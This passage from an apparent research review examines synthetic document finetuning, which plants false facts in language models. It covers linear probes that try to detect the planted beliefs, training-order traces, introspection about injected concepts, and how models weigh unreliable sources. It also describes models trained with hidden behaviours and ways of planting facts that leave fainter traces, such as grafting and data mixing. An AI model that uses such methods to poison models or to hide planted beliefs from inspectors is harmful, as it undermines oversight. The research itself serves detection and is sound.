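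w·h ≈ a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + …,

so w·dᵢ measures how far a feature pushes the verdict towards "true" (if positive) or "false" (if negative). The researchers fitted a mass-mean probe to all 60 facts and examined the 20 features with the largest scores by hand.

| What the feature responds to | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being Canada's capital | −0.36 |
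| Things that are statistically or socially normal | +0.34 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Physics hypotheticals, such as a baseball pitched near the speed of light | −0.26 |

Two of these features, one for conspiracy theories and one for hypotheticals, are obviously related to falsehood. One planted fact, that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall, resembles a conspiracy theory even before any training. The hypothetical feature suggests that the model may represent some planted facts as descriptions of an imagined world.

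The two features for normal and cautious things cast more doubt on reading the direction as disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that their fabricated documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and they suspect the probe relies on this. The planted truths may control for only part of this difference. Their documents came from the same pipeline, but a document about bees breaking the sound barrier is likely to express more surprise than one about something true.

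The scores also measure only how the features align with the probe, not how active each one is when the model reads a planted fact. The researchers trained the dictionary on the original instruction-tuned model, so it may not contain any feature that the planting created.

### Spread to related beliefs

If a model represents a planted claim as true, it should also start to represent the claim's consequences as true. An independent researcher tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a mass-mean probe trained on statements about Spanish translations. The planted facts were the cake-baking falsehoods, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the claim that arithmetic results depend on location. For each fact, the probe scored 20 statements that the fact made more likely and their negations. One consequence of the planet claim was that schools had updated their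 science curricula.

| Planted claim and model | Claim before training | Change in claim | Change in consequences | Change in negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking, 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking, 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable arithmetic, 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
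| Variable arithmetic, 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The scores for the planted claims all rose, but in the 8B model the scores for their consequences clearly rose too only for arithmetic. In the smaller model the change spread more widely, and it also affected the scores for unrelated statements, which should have stayed the same. After training, the 8B model's score for the cake claim was only 0.47, slightly nearer to false than to true.

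The starting values are a reason for caution about the method. The probe scored the 8B model's belief in the new planet at 0.85 before the model was trained on any documents about it. The claim may have sounded plausible, or the score may have meant little because the model had not learned the answer.

Planting the facts also made the probe worse at separating simple truths from simple falsehoods. In the original 8B model, their average scores differed by 0.88. After planting, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67, depending on the fact, and refitting the probe did not restore it. The researcher attributed this to training on falsehoods, because training on two neutral or truthful datasets left the gap unchanged. But a third control dataset, of mathematical reasoning, reduced it to 0.75, a larger drop than the cake documents caused. Some of the drop may therefore come from training on any unusual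 kind of text.

### Facts supplied in a prompt tag

The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to act on facts in its prompt is harder to interpret because it may have learned to accept those facts or only to write as if they were true.

Each training document followed a labelled tag that stated its fact, and only the document's tokens counted towards the loss. The researchers trained the main version of the model, built on Qwen3-8B, on about 500 documents for each of 1,025 facts. Some of the facts were true, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. The researchers also included ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or a tag with an irrelevant fact. When trained on the documents alone, the model often asserted the false facts even without the tag.

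Sutradhar and Roger define "belief rate" as the share of answers that act on the tagged fact and never name the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning. The rise from 0.09 to 0.86 described earlier slowed to about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in training facts after the first hundred. The new facts in that test came from the same generator as the training facts. For 50 false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged facts about 90 per cent of the time but usually named the prompt as their source, so its belief rate never exceeded 0.2.

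Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. This trains the model on the very behaviour that the belief rate measures, so a high rate afterwards is weak evidence of belief. They therefore looked for signs of doubt inside the model with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed. The lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards:

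token scores = U · norm(Jₗhₗ).

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, and Jₗ is a fitted matrix that maps it into the final layer's representation space. The model's own last steps, norm and U, then turn the result into a score for every vocabulary token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28.

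| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten, as the tag closes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | Another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The SDF models are the most convincing comparison because they still registered other falsehoods as false. Their near-zero reading for their own planted fact therefore isn't simply the result of training that disabled the signal.

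The evidence for the tagged model is less clear. Lenses refitted to each trained model gave the same result as the lens fitted to the original model, which is evidence against the explanation that finetuning changed the activations so that the original lens no longer worked. However, training also lowered the count for false statements in an ordinary system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. This may be because an editing step had removed all hedging and every hint of the true fact from the training documents. A model trained on such text may stop producing words of doubt after a false statement, whether or not it represents the statement as false.

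Sutradhar and Roger also compared the count with how often the model kept a fact after the user had objected twice. The original model kept false facts in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the tagged model in 47 per cent, which matches the difference in their lens readings. But the count did not predict which facts the tagged model would keep (a rank correlation of +0.03). After reinforcement learning, it predicted them moderately well (−0.37). The lens is therefore better at comparing models than at identifying which facts a model will keep.

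### From separation to disbelief

If a probe separates planted facts from genuine knowledge, it takes four premises to conclude that the model disbelieves the planted facts.

1. The probe separates planted falsehoods from true statements.
2. It does this by detecting that they are false.
3. The model uses the same signal in its answers and actions.
4. A model that does so disbelieves the claim.

The adversarial probe supports the premise about separation for most of the egregious and subtle facts, though only in an 8B model.

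Whether the probe detects falsity is much less certain. Planted falsehoods are also recent, machine-written, surprising and thinly supported by the rest of the training data, and the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies five of the same false facts. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces that finetuning left in the model's activations, but it also affected how strongly the model believed the facts.

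Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, shows that traces of finetuning can easily be mistaken for a signal about truth. She finetuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A probe told the two copies apart with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. But a probe could also detect finetuning with a low-rank adapter almost as well, whatever the training data contained. Her controls suggest that this trace of finetuning is largely distinct from the signal about honesty. Even so, the direction she found performed near chance when she paraphrased the questions.

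That fingerprint is a smaller problem for the adversarial probe, which compares statements within one model, because an effect that finetuning has equally on every statement can't help the probe tell them apart. The problem remains if the adapter has a larger effect on statements about the topics in its training documents. The planted truths help rule this out.

To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers could push the activations for the inverse cube law towards "true" along the adversarial direction and see whether the model stops criticising the law. Zolfaghari tried a similar intervention on her own direction and found no reliable effect, partly because any push strong enough to change the answers also made the text less fluent. Without such a test, the model may not be using the signal at all. There is some evidence that it often doesn't, since SDF models mostly stood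 by subtle planted facts in debates and critiques even though the adversarial probe could usually detect such facts. This comparison is loose because the debates used the 70B model.

Even a signal that the model does use may not amount to disbelief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one could look up. A signal might make the model reject the inverse cube law when it critiques a text but have no influence when it solves a problem. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a model can carry more than one signal of this kind. When models played people from the past, the direction that separated what people of that era believed from what they thought false was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so a statement can count as accepted on one direction and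 false on another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that checking whether SDF has planted a belief takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief in a model, so knowing what the documents contained does not make the check easier.

### From a failed probe to "the model cannot tell"

It also takes several steps to reach the opposite conclusion about the planted facts that the adversarial probe missed, which is that the model can't distinguish them from genuine knowledge if no linear probe can.

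1. The adversarial probe failed to flag the planted fact.
2. Therefore no direction in the activations would flag it.
3. Therefore the activations contain nothing that distinguishes it from genuine knowledge.
4. Therefore the model cannot tell that it is false.

The probe may not have failed on some of the after-cutoff facts. As noted earlier, two of the five on the published list are true or nearly true. If the researchers used those versions, the probe was correct not to flag them.

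Slocum and colleagues call the facts that the probe missed "linearly indiscriminable" from true claims, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They looked for a single direction in one layer that worked across 59 other facts at once. A different direction might work only for recent political events, or the signal might be clear in another layer, as the work on negated statements suggests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also points out that poor transfer is weak evidence that no general direction exists.

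The experiment was also small for such a search. Activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so many different directions fit 59 facts equally well. Adding more questions about each fact helps only a little, since questions about the same fact share most of their content. Each before-cutoff falsehood was tested with a probe trained on only four others of that kind. The miss rate of three in five is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 per cent if the five facts are treated as a random sample.

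Even if a much larger experiment ruled out every direction, the information could still be present in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with genuine facts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and planted ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe computes w₁x + w₂y + b, so its scores for the two genuine facts add up to 2b, and so do its scores for the two planted ones. To give genuine facts positive scores and planted facts negative scores, b would have to be both positive and negative. But multiplying x by y gives 1 for every genuine fact and −1 for every planted one. A small neural network can learn that rule, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes a small neural network among its probes. A language model's own feed-forward layers are also nonlinear, so the model could use such information itself.

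For after-cutoff facts, the missing signal may be unrelated to the planting. The small models in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* represented truths and falsehoods alike when they had not learned the answer, even without planted facts. Llama's training data did not cover those months, so the model had nothing to compare the planted claims with, and in that narrow sense it probably couldn't identify them as false. The before-cutoff facts are a better test because they contradict events in the training data, but the probe missed only three of them.

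A model may also be able to work out that a claim is false without having stored it as false. It could calculate the length of Jupiter's year from the inverse cube law and find that the result doesn't match the figure it has learned. A probe that reads the activations at the end of a short answer would miss this, because the contradiction appears only after the calculation. In the reasoning experiments, though, Qwen3-32B seldom changed its answer, even when the researchers told it to look for contradictions.

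## Whether models recognise what they were recently trained on

A model that has accepted a planted claim as true might still recognise that it learned the claim recently. This would help most in detecting the plausible falsehoods that even adversarial probes missed, because recent training could leave a trace even when a claim fits the model's older knowledge. But newly learned truths would carry the same trace, so the model would still need some reason to distrust what it had learned recently.

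### Training order in the activations

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a trace in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They took questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, such as "xyzab", so that the model could not draw on its pretraining. They split the aliases into six groups and finetuned the model on each group in turn, with five passes per group. Then they asked a kind of question absent from the training, such as "What does xyzab mean?", and recorded the model's activations before it answered.

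Averaging the activations for each group gives six points, c₁ to c₆. The researchers averaged the difference c₁ − c₆ over two training runs and four test questions to get a direction r, and measured each group's position along it as r·cᵢ. The groups fell in the order of training. The first and last groups are far apart more or less by construction, but the four in between would fall in the right order by chance about one time in 24. Two further runs not used to compute r gave the same order. The lines from separate runs were also roughly parallel, so the researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

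The group averages fell in order, but the individual aliases overlapped heavily. To measure how well the activations identify a single alias's stage, the researchers trained linear probes on some aliases and tested them on others.

| Task (guessing gives 50%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First or sixth group, random aliases | Over 90% |
| The same, after 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together | About 63% |
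| First or sixth group, aliases made of ordinary words | About 80% |
| The same, after the mixed training | About 60% |
| First or last group, Llama-3.1-8B trained with a low-rank adapter | About 85% |
| First or second stage, as reported by a model finetuned to answer | 79.8% |

Probes were less accurate on neighbouring groups, especially early ones. Their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers mixed the six groups from the start, used a model that hadn't been finetuned or shuffled the labels. Training on five times as many different sentences, once each, worked as well as repeating the smaller set.

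Only the last row of the table concerns what a model can report. Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned a model on two groups in turn, then trained it to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8 per cent of the aliases held out of this extra training, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.67 if it did equally well on both stages. The model can therefore use the information after being trained to do so. The researchers leave open whether any model does this without such training.

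What the direction measures is less clear. When the researchers trained the model on one of the groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the "most recent" end, so the direction does not record when the model was first trained on a name. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it that way, so the amount of training matters too. Even "recency" is a doubtful label, because after the mixed training the model had been trained on all six groups equally recently, yet their averages still lay in the original order.

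A model might simply be more confident about recently learned names, or produce larger activations for them. The researchers tested this by measuring six properties of the activations, including their overall size, and selecting probe training data in which each combination of values was equally common in both stages. At eight of the last ten token positions, this lowered accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. Balancing seven measures of the model's next-token scores had a larger effect, but only at the other two positions. Balancing measures taken from 20 sampled continuations reduced accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. No single set of measures explains the whole effect, but the researchers balanced each set separately, so several small effects could still add up.

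The aliases also differ from most planted facts because "xyzab" appeared in only one stage of training, whereas cakes and gravity came up throughout pretraining. In a closer comparison, the researchers included every person in both of two stages but asked different questions in each, then used a probe to identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared. The probe was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and the signal disappeared completely after mixed training. It may therefore be much easier to tell when a model was trained on a claim about an invented company than on a new claim about gravity.

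The amount of training is another complication, because extra training on a topic makes it look more recent. SDF puts a single claim in tens of thousands of documents, but a heavily discussed true topic could look more recent than a false one planted in fewer documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest that a model which found one planted belief might use training order to find others planted at the same time. Their experiments included no planted false beliefs, so this remains a conjecture.

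### Traces on unrelated text

To use a training-order probe, an inspector already needs a name or claim to ask about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a way to find the subject of the training without one. The researchers ran a finetuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and compared their activations at the first five tokens:

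δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after finetuning − hⱼ before finetuning).

Here hⱼ is the middle layer's activation at token position j. If finetuning affected the model only on text about the finetuning subject, these differences should carry little information about that subject.

The differences contained a great deal of information about what the models had been trained on. The researchers translated each difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that repeats words in pairs and seeing which word the model produced next. For a small Gemma model trained on the false facts about cake baking, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also added a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the Gemma model began writing about a cake-baking method.

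They tested 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. GPT-5 served as an investigator, trying to work out what each model's training had been about. Given the words and the altered answers, it was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. For the cake model, it correctly identified the subject as technical cooking instruction, and a grader scored its answer 3 out of 5.

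Recognising the subject of the training is different from recognising that its content is false, since a model trained on 40,000 accurate documents about baking would presumably show a similar trace. The comparison also requires the original model's activations, and a finetuned model has no copy of them.

The researchers think these traces are a kind of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by favouring cakes regardless of context. Consistent with this, removing the constant shift made the finetuned models worse at predicting their training documents and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data means that a constant bias towards cakes worsens predictions on some of the training text, and this mixing removed most of the trace. As noted earlier, it can also weaken the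 planted belief, so a faint trace could mean either that the developer mixed the data well or that the planting failed. An inspector would need to test the model's answers to find out which.

### What models report about their training

The most direct test of recognition is to ask a finetuned model which false information it was trained on. A fair test would also include asking it, in a separate conversation, which true information it was trained on.

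Asking only the first question could be misleading. Suppose a model names the inverse cube law in 40 of 100 answers when asked for false training data. If it names the law just as often when asked for true training data, d′ is zero, and the model is not using the word "false" to choose its answer.

Salience, meaning how readily the model brings up a topic, could produce such a result. After training on 20 million tokens that are almost entirely about gravity, a model will tend to mention gravity when asked an open question about what it has learned. The same result could also occur if the model recognises the gravity documents as recent training but doesn't know that they are false. To distinguish salience from recognition, researchers would need to ask a question unrelated to training, such as a request for an interesting fact. If the model brings up gravity just as often in reply, its answer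 to the training question is no evidence of recognition.

Asking a model to list its most surprising beliefs avoids telling it that it was finetuned, but the reason for its answer is still ambiguous. The model might list the inverse cube law because the law conflicts with the rest of physics, because training made it salient, or because the fabricated documents repeatedly described it as surprising. A model could fully believe a claim while having learned that people find it surprising.

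A user who guides a model over several turns may have more success in getting it to identify what it was recently trained on, but the user's hints can give away the answer. If the user asks first about science, then physics, then forces that weaken with distance, even a model without the recent training will probably end up discussing gravity. A fair test would hold the same conversation with the original model and with a model trained on true documents about the same subject.

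How a model is trained also affects what it brings up. Slocum and colleagues put a tag before each document to stop their models from mentioning the planted fact everywhere. The tag acts as a trigger, and a normal conversation does not contain it. A model trained this way that fails to name its planted fact may therefore have learned the fact thoroughly and only lack the trigger.

In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describe the opposite problem. Their models could recite planted facts but ignored them during tests, so the researchers dropped the tag and sometimes the web pages.

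They got the best results by putting the test's own prompt in front of the training documents, which tied the planted knowledge to that situation. However, some of the models then began to write like web pages instead of like assistants. Making the documents resemble the task also helped. For a test in which the model rewrites computer code in TypeScript, for example, they suggest documents about what European regulators require of people rewriting TypeScript code, because the model might never recall general statements about the regulators' preferences. Whether a model mentions a planted fact may therefore depend on how closely the question resembles the documents, and asking one open question about recent training is a poor way to find everything the model has learned.

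A model can also infer from a claim's date that it learned the claim late, without any memory of learning it. If a claim concerns January 2025 and the model's original training data ended earlier, the date alone shows that the claim came later. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar effect when they put false facts in a tag in the prompt. Their models were worse at presenting claims about events after the training cutoff as their own knowledge, apparently because they had no other source for such claims and so attributed them to the prompt. A recognition test needs planted and unplanted claims with similar dates so that the model can't succeed by using the dates alone.

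When a model writes that it remembers something, it may be wrong about where the claim came from. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts, the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the model's reasoning included the words "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". The model had never trained on a document containing that statement. Its training had rewarded writing as though the tagged fact were ordinary knowledge, and "I remember" fits that style. The researchers chose their transcripts from answers that did not name the prompt, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

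### Real, famous-fictional and made-up things

A model might also recognise fabricated material because it looks unreal. A researcher could test this by asking a model to rate how realistic a document seems, before and after training it on other documents from the same generator. If the rating rose, the model might have come to accept the invented world, but it might also find the style more familiar. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher would need both versions of the model to rate fabricated documents in an unfamiliar style and real web pages on the same subjects.

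Asking about single names removes most of the influence of style. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, developed the real-or-fictional test that Sutradhar and Roger later used. They give the model a question such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

Tavoxidine does not exist. The test covers real things such as penicillin, famous fictions such as the Millennium Falcon, made-up names that appear nowhere in the training documents, and invented things that the documents describe. A model that had learned only what the documents claim would accept the last group as real and judge the others as before. The researchers use "reality drift" for any decline in how well a model separates real things from famous fictions and from made-up names absent from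 the documents.

They mainly studied models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as promoting themselves or favouring animal welfare. That training starts with SDF on documents about a model with the behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, belief in the things invented for the documents rose from 25 to 95 per cent. The probability the model gave to the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, being real also rose, from 3 to 53 per cent, and the probability for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

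The table gives differences in average probability, in percentage points. "Grafted" refers to the researchers' remedy, in which they train the model on the documents before it has become an assistant, save the change in the weights, and add that change to the finished assistant.

| Qwen3-14B, what the documents taught | Original | SDF on the assistant | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviours: real minus made-up, by question | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
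| Hidden behaviours: real minus famous fiction, by question | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Hidden behaviours: real minus made-up, by truth probe | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Five false facts: real minus made-up, by question | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |

Training on false facts did less damage than training on hidden behaviours, perhaps because the false-fact documents contain fewer invented organisations. Grafting planted the false facts slightly less firmly than ordinary SDF, with a belief score of 82 compared with 93. To allow for this, Nutter and colleagues compared the grafted model with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary SDF model that had a belief score of 84. That checkpoint separated real from made-up things by only 60.3 points, so weaker belief does not explain the advantage of grafting.

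The masked tag that controls salience also reduced drift. Without the tag, the SDF models with hidden behaviours assigned made-up things an average 59 per cent chance of being real. With it, the average fell to 28 per cent, but the models also showed the intended behaviour less. The model may learn that the documents' loose standards for what exists apply mainly after the tag.

#### Which judgement changes

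On the question test, the gap shrank almost entirely because the models gave made-up things a higher chance of being real, not because they gave real things a lower one. The SDF versions of Qwen3-14B still gave real things about a 90 per cent chance of being real. Sutradhar and Roger found the same in Qwen3-8B, where the average for real things stayed near 0.95.

The truth probe gave nearly the opposite result. Its score for real things fell from 76 per cent in the original Qwen3-14B to 60 per cent after SDF, while its score for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because real things scored lower. Nutter and colleagues trained the probe on unrelated factual statements, and even before SDF it separated real from made-up things much less well than the question did, so its percentages are a weaker measure of what the model would say. Still, the question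 test alone does not show that real things were unaffected.

Part of the change on the question test may also be a general preference for the word "real". Sutradhar and Roger argue that subtracting one average from the other cancels such a preference, but this fails when the real things are already close to the maximum. One can see this by converting their averages to odds, p/(1 − p):

1. For invented things, the odds of "real" rose from 0.008/0.992 ≈ 0.0081 to 0.343/0.657 ≈ 0.52, or about 65 times.
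2. For famous fictions, they rose from 0.002/0.998 ≈ 0.0020 to 0.063/0.937 ≈ 0.067, or about 34 times.
3. For the real things paired with the invented ones, the odds started at 0.946/0.054 ≈ 17.5. A general preference that multiplied all odds by 65 would raise them to about 1,140, a probability of 0.999.

Such a preference would therefore reduce the gap between real and invented things to about 0.999 − 0.343 = 0.66, close to the observed 0.62. The odds for the famous fictions changed about half as much as those for the invented things, although the famous fictions seemed well protected when measured by the gap. The preference would also have raised the real things to 0.999, but they reached only 0.963, and those paired with famous fictions fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.988. This rough calculation treats averages as single values, but it suggests that the models both came to favour the word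 "real" and lost some ability to tell the two groups apart.

SDF therefore weakens a clue that the model might otherwise have used to recognise what it was trained on. A model that is unsure whether Tavoxidine exists is less able to notice that a scientist in its training documents is invented. An outside inspector might infer from the model's greater acceptance of unfamiliar names that someone has finetuned it, but not which names were in the documents. The scores of the planted names are a better clue to that, since in the hidden-behaviour models they were far higher than those of unrelated made-up names.

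#### When the documents arrive earlier

Drift, in which a model also rates unrelated made-up things as more likely to be real, is largely a result of planting facts late. Nutter and colleagues trained one model on the synthetic documents before teaching it to follow instructions, and another afterwards. Both gave the invented things from the documents about a 95 per cent chance of being real. Compared with a control model not trained on the documents, the model trained early rated unrelated made-up things only 5 percentage points higher, while the model trained late rated them roughly 30 points higher.

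The researchers found a similar difference in a larger open model, OLMo-3-32B. They trained separate adapters at several points in its development, and only the adapter trained before instruction training kept nearly all of the separation between real and made-up things. It worked even when they added it to later versions of the model. But on the finished assistant, it produced less of the intended behaviour than an adapter trained on that version, so some of the benefit may come from weaker learning.

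Most researchers plant false facts late in training, whereas an attacker who poisons pretraining data does so early. A poisoned commercial model may therefore not show the blurred distinction between what is real and what is not seen in research models. Its developer would also have trained it on a lot of other text after the false pages, which might weaken any trace of training order, as the mixed training did in *Fresh in Memory*.

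### Concepts inserted into activations

Some direct evidence suggests that language models can detect tampering with their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic computed directions that represent particular concepts, added them to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought in control trials without an injection.

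The main worry about such results is that an injection can change the model's answer without the model detecting it. Adding a direction for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so naming bread is weak evidence of detection by itself. Lindsey therefore looked for answers in which the model reported something unusual before mentioning the concept. A strong injection might also make a model answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this with questions whose correct answer is no, and the injections did not make Claude more likely to answer yes in general.

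Ferrara's two studies of open models, described earlier, were less encouraging. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain, and another model's yes-or-no reports carried no information. These models are smaller than Claude and the injected states were different, so the results do not contradict Lindsey's, but they make it unsafe to assume that every language model has the ability.

Even a model that could reliably detect injected concepts might not recognise planted facts. An injection changes the activation at one layer from h to

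h + αv,

where v is the concept's direction and α is the strength. The weights are unchanged, so the later layers receive something the earlier layers would not normally have produced from that text. This mismatch gives the model something to detect. When SDF changes the weights from W to W + BA, the new activation is simply what those weights produce. The model has no second set of activations, computed with W, that would reveal the difference. The training has also adjusted later layers together with earlier ones, including any part that might have reported something odd.

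The constant shift left by narrow finetuning is the closest thing in these models to an injected concept, since it resembles a weak injection of "cakes" into every text the model reads. Researchers could add the same shift to the original model, then ask both models whether they detect it. If only the original model did, the finetuned one would have come to treat the shift as normal. Even if both did, they would be reporting a preoccupation with cakes and would still have to identify 450°F as the false part.

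## Whether models weigh the source of a training document

A model that can't later identify a planted fact as recent might still have resisted it during training because the documents looked unreliable. Discounting a source while learning is a different ability from naming the source afterwards. A person may dismiss a tabloid story and a month later forget where they read it, or remember that it came from a tabloid and still half believe it. Researchers have mostly tested language models for these two abilities in separate experiments.

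### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on one reliable and one unreliable source, then tested whether this changed what it learned from new statements. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. The sources were two tags, each a random string of six characters. The tags "kalpor" and "wembit" below are made up for illustration.

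1. In the first stage, definitions tagged "kalpor" are always right. The model trains on "kalpor xyz Cleopatra" and, as a separate example, on the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".
2. Definitions tagged "wembit" are always wrong. The model trains on "wembit abc Socrates", but the questions about abc have answers that don't fit Socrates, such as British nationality.
3. In the second stage, the model trains only on new definitions, such as "kalpor bgn Darwin" and "wembit qwe Curie". It sees no questions about bgn or qwe.
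4. The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did. If the model has absorbed both definitions equally, it should answer "scientist" equally often.

The model's answers matched the new definitions more often when those definitions carried the tag that had been reliable. The second stage had no questions to answer, so nothing in it rewarded this behavior. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them as facts. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, without anyone designing it to.

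Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. They averaged over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. In each run, about 1,000 people had definitions with each tag in the first stage, and 320 in the second. The gap was wider when they asked directly who an alias was, although the model got fewer of those questions right. The model did not completely ignore definitions with the unreliable tag. In the first stage, wrong definitions slightly lowered its accuracy compared with no definition, so it must have absorbed them to some extent.

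In the second stage, the model learned who aliases referred to better from definitions with a third tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust, and the researchers could not explain it. When they merged the two stages into one, the model learned better from the reliable tag than from the new one. Perhaps the first stage made the model less responsive to both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one.

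The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When one was right 95 per cent of the time and the other wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. The tag's overall reliability influenced the model more than the questions and answers it had seen about those particular aliases. If this carries over to real text, a false page on a normally accurate site would be especially harmful.

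"Reliable" in this experiment means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. A model could also treat a large body of falsehoods as reliable if they support one another, and the researchers give conspiracy theories as an example.

In the Pythia family, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, and weakly in a tiny language model trained from scratch on lists of numbers. An image classifier showed it too, with a pattern of pixels as the tag. But when the researchers asked the models who an alias referred to, they found the effect only if the definition ended with the person's name. Signs of reliability don't appear in a fixed position in real documents, and the researchers didn't test the effect on ordinary training text.

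### How the discounting might work

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient g_D of a definition is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss on that definition fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. If g_Q is the gradient for a question about the same alias, the step changes the loss on the question by roughly

ΔL_Q ≈ −η g_Q · g_D,

where η is the step size. When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. When they are at right angles, the model learns the sentence but its answer barely changes.

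After the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of these gradients for aliases the model had not yet trained on. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, as the explanation predicts. They suspect that training on small batches favours gradients that point in similar directions. The effect weakened as they enlarged the batches and essentially vanished when each step used the whole dataset. However, the model's general accuracy also fell, which makes this result hard to interpret.

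The other proposal is that the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learns to retrieve from the reliable store more often. To test whether the model retrieves the tag when it answers, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations during a question about an alias, which tag had introduced that alias. The probe did no better than guessing, except when the alias came before the tag in the definitions.

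The failed probe is some evidence that the model doesn't recall the tag and then use it to judge whether the definition is reliable. The model seems to have given a source less weight without storing the source's identity in an easily readable form. A model could therefore give a document less weight during training and still be unable to identify later where the document's claim came from.

### Web addresses as source labels

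Developers can put a web page's address in front of its text to indicate where the text came from. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested a simplified version of this. It measured how much useful knowledge a model stores relative to its size when seven-eighths of the training data is junk. The junk greatly reduced this amount unless the model was trained for much longer. Adding one special token to the useful documents, as a stand-in for a label like "wikipedia.org", reversed much of this loss. With the token, a model trained on each useful fact 300 times stored about as much useful knowledge as one trained on each fact 100 times with no junk.

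They conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn from them first. This result is important for efficiency, but the junk consisted of random facts that did not contradict the useful ones, so the experiment did not test how a model handles conflicting accounts of the same thing.

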